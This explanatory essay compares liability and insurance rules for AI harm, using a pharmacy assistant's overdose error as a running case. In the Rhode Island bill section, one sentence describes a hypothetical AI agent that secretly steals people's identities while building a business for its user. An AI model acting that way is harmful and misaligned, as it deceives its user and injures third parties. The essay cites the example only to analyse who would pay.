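A deployer that pays an injured person may have just as much trouble collecting from a developer. If the pharmacy downloaded a model under the MIT licence, it agreed that the developer would owe it nothing. The injured customer did not agree to that, but may have to sue a foreign company or a university research group with no commercial income from the model.

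The pharmacy might instead buy the finished assistant from a small software firm that built it on a commercial model. The firm can promise to cover every claim, but if it has only $100,000, the promise is worth at most that. Because the pharmacy has no contract with the developer, the developer's cap does not bind it, and it could seek the developer's full $600,000 share if local law allows the claim. The developer would then seek reimbursement under its own contract with the software firm, but could recover no more than the same $100,000.

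This gives a deployer a practical reason to ask about a supplier's assets and insurance before relying on its indemnity. Car makers can demand proof of both, but a single pharmacy signing a large developer's standard terms usually cannot.

### Insurers in 2026

Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered AI accidents by default, because their wording did not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any trained model that can create text, images, code or other content (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Another removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the products part of a policy (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage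 Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

The pharmacy's overdose is a bodily injury, so either exclusion could leave it uninsured. The pharmacy and its insurer would probably disagree about whether Version B applies. The pharmacy would say that the loss arose out of a typing error in its database, and the insurer would reply that the customer got the wrong dose from a chatbot. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used might be enough to exclude a claim.

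More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Allen, 2026). Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those that asked state regulators for permission, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports. But AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports. So a deployer may not learn whether it has cover until it makes a claim.

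Insurers struggle to price the risk. Allen lists AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so there is no typical claim. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI, and one faulty model can injure many policyholders' customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim a year. If the accidents are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims, or $10 million. If all the pharmacies use the same model and one bad update causes an overdose at each, it owes $1 billion.

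Some insurers do sell AI cover. CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Allen puts the highest limits on these specialist policies at $25–50 million per customer. That is plenty for one overdose, but a small pharmacy may not be able to afford the policy. Cover for other harms is patchier. Product liability insurance does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, according to *Gallagher Re*, a report on gaps in AI cover.

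The developers are short of insurance too. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, enough to pay 300 overdose claims of $1 million each. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company warned investors in October that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Both companies have other money, so joint and several liability would still protect the victim of a single accident, but it would protect victims much less if one fault injured thousands of people in the same week.

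### What compulsory insurance would fix

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. A similar rule for AI deployers would help with the judgment-proof problem, because a pharmacy with few assets has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. Without the check, and with no extra testing by the developer, the pharmacy has a 10% chance of losing its assets of 300, an expected loss of 30. Insurance against the full loss of 1,000 would cost at least 100, and most of that premium would protect the customer rather than the pharmacy.

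If the law requires the insurance anyway, the injured customer gets paid. The effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can verify the check. If so, it can charge a pharmacy that runs the check 70 instead of 100, and the pharmacy will spend 16 to save 30. If not, the premium is the same either way and the check saves the pharmacy nothing, compared with 9 without insurance. Compulsory insurance would then compensate more victims but might also lead to more injuries.

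Better monitoring could help. The start-up Harbor plans to watch every AI agent a company runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor had raised $10 million by October, so it is a very small part of the market.

A law that requires insurance also amounts to a ban on medicine assistants if no insurer will cover them. For losses too large for private insurers, Allen proposes a government backstop like the one for terrorism, and the nuclear industry's shared fund is another possible model. Either would need a rule on how much developers contribute, or deployers and taxpayers would carry a risk that developers help create.

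Compulsory insurance for deployers would not by itself shift costs to developers. An insurer that pays the pharmacy's customer normally takes over the pharmacy's rights against the developer, subject to the same limits. It could therefore pay $1 million for an error the developer caused, recover only $50,000, and then raise premiums for every pharmacy that uses the model. Britain's law on self-driving cars avoids this by giving the insurer its own claim against anyone who was liable to the victim. A compulsory scheme for AI would need a similar provision to make developers pay for faults that only they can repair.

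## How do the proposed rules decide the same three accidents?

In all three versions of the pharmacy accident, the same customer was hospitalized and the loss was $1 million. In version A, the model converted the units wrongly. In version B, the pharmacy had entered the wrong dose and switched off its check. In version C, the model and the database each worked as documented but treated the same number differently. Academics, campaigners and trade groups have proposed several rules that could decide who pays, while Ramakrishnan would develop negligence law instead. For now, we assume that both companies can pay and that no contract limits what one can recover from the other.

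### The deployer answers first

Under this rule the customer claims from the pharmacy in every version, without having to find out which company made the mistake. The pharmacy then tries to recover the money from the developer, much as a car maker does after paying for a supplier's defective brakes. It should succeed in version A, where the fault was in the model. The pharmacy bears the loss in version B, and probably in version C too, because the model worked as documented.

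The main argument for the rule is that the pharmacy chose to let patients rely on the model. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) add that too much liability for developers would favour large firms, which can bear the legal risk more easily, and might steer development towards uses for which developers have little liability. They would hold a deployer that adapts an openly released model liable first, because the adaptation creates new risks, but they do not want deployers to answer for everything.

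The rule is hard on small deployers. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from a group that campaigns on AI risks, criticizes developers for using contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the AI model. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that the last company in contact with the user may be unable to correct a fault. Supporters can reply that recourse sends the cost back to the developer, but this works only if the pharmacy can afford to sue a much larger company and its contract lets it recover more than a token sum.

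### The developer is strictly liable

A person who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil would apply the same rule to developing the most powerful AI systems. Weil thinks courts ask too little in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. In an AI case, Weil expects a court to ask whether the developer used the standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Those techniques may not be good enough, so a developer could use all of them and still cause a disaster.

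Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for near misses, so that a company pays for the disaster it risked as well as the harm it caused. These damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every such disaster, but only ten times as large if there are ten.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill has a similar aim. It would make a developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. Deployers would be exempt. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would instead limit lawsuits over harm on about the same scale if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech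 Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

One overdose is far below these thresholds, so courts would still decide all three versions under ordinary law. But the Institute's bill counts the total harm over any 12-month period. If the faulty conversion in version A killed 100 patients in different hospitals within a year, the developer could be strictly liable for all of them.

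A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, SB 358, would cover smaller accidents. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that secretly steals people's identities after a user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The victims would have to prove that a human who did the same would have committed a tort, meaning a wrong for which people can sue. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that fine-tuned the model or built software around it intended the theft or could reasonably have foreseen it. If they proved both, the developer would have to pay.

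Weil defends the bill as a protection for third parties, so suppose that a parent asked the question and a child took the overdose. In version A, a human adviser who made the same error would probably have been negligent. The developer would pay if the pharmacy could not reasonably have foreseen the error, but not if a few test questions would have revealed it. In version B, an adviser who correctly converted the dose in the employer's records would probably have done nothing wrong, so the family would have to sue the pharmacy for negligence. In version C, an adviser who guessed a missing unit might have been negligent, but the pharmacy had both manuals and could have foreseen the mix-up, so the family would probably have to sue the pharmacy in that case too.

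A simpler rule would make the developer strictly liable for every harm its model's answers cause. The customer would then collect from the developer even in version B, where the harm came from a typing error the developer could not see. Unless the developer could recover that money from the pharmacy, the pharmacy would have no reason to keep its check on.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, doubts that developers would learn much from strict liability. Strict liability pushes a company to use what it knows about preventing harm, but it only penalizes a developer that knows no affordable way to prevent the harm. Weil considers that penalty useful because such a developer may need to withhold the model until safety techniques improve.

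The burden on developers that publish their weights is harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold them liable for foreseeable catastrophes involving any modified copy for five years after release, although they cannot repair or recall the copies. One reply is that they can test the model thoroughly before publishing it. The bill also covers only very large models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and exempts universities and start-ups.

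### Both companies are jointly liable

Kretschmer and colleagues would make the developer and the deployer jointly liable in some cases, depending on whether the AI system keeps changing after launch and whether the problem in its data came from outside events or from someone's behaviour.

For example, a parking garage installs a system that reads licence plates and rarely needs updating. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer is liable for failing to update the system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the garage is liable. A chatbot, by contrast, changes constantly and learns from its users. The developer alone is liable if the chatbot works badly in a language that is rare in its training data. If someone deliberately feeds it biased data, the developer and the deployer are both liable, because both can design defences against this.

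The pharmacy's assistant is more like the chatbot. The faulty conversion in version A looks like a gap in the model's training, so the developer alone would be liable. Version B fits the scheme badly. The pharmacy's own action caused the problem, and this seems to make both companies liable even though the developer had nothing to do with it. Both would probably be liable in version C as well. Kretschmer and colleagues do not explain how the companies should divide the loss. With ordinary recourse, the pharmacy would bear all of it in version B, and they would share it in version C.

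The best argument for joint liability is that both companies are often needed to fix a fault. The developer cannot retrain its model after every complaint, and the deployer may be unable to change the model at all. Kretschmer and colleagues would require both companies to correct unlawful results quickly, and would not let the developer pass this duty to the deployer by contract.

One objection is that a company may have to pay for the other's mistake. If the pharmacy goes bankrupt after version B, the developer pays for harm caused by an error in a database it never saw. But the pharmacy's customer had even less control over that database, and the developer can require its business customers to carry insurance. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot require this, which is another reason to hold the deployer liable first when the model is open.

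### Each company answers for what it knew and could control

The *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024) from the App Association, which represents small software companies, lists what each company in the supply chain should do. The developer of a foundation model should test for safety problems, explain how to adapt the model for foreseeable uses, and disclose the limitations it finds. A company that builds a finished tool should specify the tool's proper uses and design it so that people can act on its answers safely. A deployer should follow the instructions and arrange its work so that staff and customers are less likely to act on a dangerous answer.

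The framework sets out responsibilities but has no rule on damages. It could become a damages rule if each company paid for the harm it had the knowledge and ability to prevent. In version A, the developer would pay most of the loss if reasonable testing would have revealed the error, and the pharmacy might pay something for not testing volumes. In version B, the pharmacy would pay for everything. In version C, they would share the loss, and the pharmacy would probably pay more because it could read both manuals.

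This is arguably the fairest rule for the companies, since neither pays for something it could not prevent. It is less fair to the customer, who has to prove what each company knew and gets nothing for an error that neither could have discovered. A company might also avoid testing so it can claim ignorance, though a court can respond by asking what the company should have known.

A developer would often argue that it could not have foreseen the use. Choi thinks this argument is strongest when another company has retrained the model and changed its behavior greatly. But only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and a developer that sells a model to pharmacies can foresee wrong doses.

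The framework also acknowledges that small organisations find AI risks harder to manage. Negligence law usually makes no allowance for this. In Choi's example, a teenager with a new licence must drive as carefully as a professional racing driver. If courts excused a small pharmacy for lacking technical staff, its customers would have less protection than those of a large chain. It would be better for the developer to write instructions simple enough for a small pharmacy to follow.

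### One named company answers for the product

British law on self-driving cars requires a named company to answer to the regulator for how each authorised vehicle drives. A similar law could require every AI medical assistant to have a named company that also compensates injured people. The customer would know whom to claim from, and a regulator could check before launch that the company had enough money or insurance. Unlike the international rules on nuclear accidents, the law could let the named company recover money from its suppliers.

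If the pharmacy is the named company, the results in the three accidents are the same as when the deployer answers first. If the developer volunteers instead, it pays the customer in every version and recovers the money from the pharmacy in version B.

The scheme would be hard to apply to AI assistants because there could be so many of them. Britain will authorise a limited number of vehicle types, but thousands of small businesses could launch an assistant in a single week. Many of these businesses would fail a test of financial standing, leaving the market to large companies. Lawmakers could limit the scheme to dangerous uses and let a software supplier be the named company for many pharmacies. Some useful assistants would still never reach patients because no company would take legal responsibility for them.

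### Negligence, with an inference from the model's behaviour

Ramakrishnan rejects strict liability for dangerous AI partly because developers receive only some of the benefits their models create. Suppose a model that finds security flaws would be worth $100 million to the public but earn its developer only $10 million, and criminals would probably use it to do $30 million of damage. A strictly liable developer would not release it. Under negligence law, a court could consider the wider benefits and find the release reasonable. Weil would subsidise such benefits instead. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could match subsidies to so many uses, and a general subsidy would still leave the developer with a reason to block useful but risky answers.

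Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence law works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion if the company chose the safer way and $5 trillion if it chose the more profitable one. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it would choose the more profitable way. Under negligence law, a jury might decide that the company took reasonable care by choosing the safer way, and the company would then survive.

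Ramakrishnan replies to Weil's complaint that courts ask too little by arguing that courts can find a company careless for selling a product at all. Pennsylvania's supreme court said so in 2014 about drugs too harmful for anyone to use.

Injured people may still struggle to prove carelessness. Many of the experts who could testify used to work for the leading developers, and may own their shares or depend on them for access to models. Ramakrishnan would therefore add a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". It resembles an existing rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from certain kinds of accident. If a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury could find its developer careless without any further evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction:

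- A human who behaved in the same way would have committed a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud.
- The behaviour violates a clear expectation of safety, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide.
- The behaviour goes against the developer's own specific intentions for the model.

A stronger version of the doctrine would require the jury to find the developer careless unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable care.

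The customer would still have to prove the injury and its cause. A record of the conversation could show that the customer followed the assistant's advice. It would be harder to show that the developer's carelessness produced the wrong answer. If the developer did too little testing, for example, the customer must show that more testing would have prevented the overdose. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace the error through the model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi held that a court may find that a careless act caused an accident if the act made that kind of accident more likely.

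The error in version A is not a crime, but patients clearly expect a medicine assistant not to recommend five times the prescribed dose. A jury could infer from the error that the developer was careless, and the developer would use its test records to respond. The answer in version B was just as dangerous, but the pharmacy's database explains it, and the customer can easily prove that the pharmacy switched off its check. In version C, the doctrine could help the customer against the developer because it depends on how the model behaved, not on whether the model matched its documentation. The jury might find one or both companies careless.

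Ramakrishnan would also widen the developer's duty of care, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses. Suppose a small business's chatbot makes an offer by mistake, and a customer accepts it and loses money by relying on it. Ramakrishnan thinks the customer probably has no claim against the business, but sees a plausible case for allowing a claim against the developer if the developer was careless.

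The biggest weakness of negligence law remains that an injured person gets nothing if every company was careful. The stronger version of the doctrine would make this less common, because the developer would lose whenever the evidence of its care was evenly balanced. But it would not help a patient whose overdose came from an error that no reasonable test would have found.

### The results

The table assumes that courts allow recourse according to fault.

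| Rule | Who pays the customer | Who bears the cost in the end | Who gains a reason to invest in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer answers first | Pharmacy | A: developer. B and C: pharmacy | Pharmacy, and the developer if recourse works |
| Developer strictly liable for severe harm only | Ordinary law decides | Ordinary law decides | Developer, to prevent disasters |
| Rhode Island bill (injured third party) | A: developer, if the pharmacy could not foresee the error. B and C: probably pharmacy, under ordinary law | The same company | Developer for errors the pharmacy cannot foresee, pharmacy for the rest |
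| Developer strictly liable for every harm | Developer | A: developer. B: pharmacy. C: shared | Developer, and the pharmacy if recourse works |
| Joint liability (Kretschmer and colleagues, with recourse) | A: developer. B and C: either company | A: developer. B: pharmacy. C: shared | Both |
| Knowledge and control | A: mostly developer. B: pharmacy. C: each pays its share | The same companies | Both, for errors they could discover |
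| Named company, if it is the pharmacy | Pharmacy | A: developer. B and C: pharmacy | Pharmacy, and the developer if recourse works |
| Negligence with the malfunction doctrine | A: probably developer. B: pharmacy. C: whichever was careless | The same companies, or the customer if neither was careless | Both, for precautions that courts can judge |

The pharmacy's actual contract would change the outcome of version A most. If the customer collects from the pharmacy, the $50,000 cap leaves the pharmacy with most of the cost of the developer's error. If the customer collects from the developer, an indemnity clause could have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute would void such indemnities, but only in a bill about catastrophes.

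The outcome in Version B changes most if the pharmacy cannot pay. The customer then bears the unpaid part of the loss, unless the rule also makes the developer liable or the law requires insurance.
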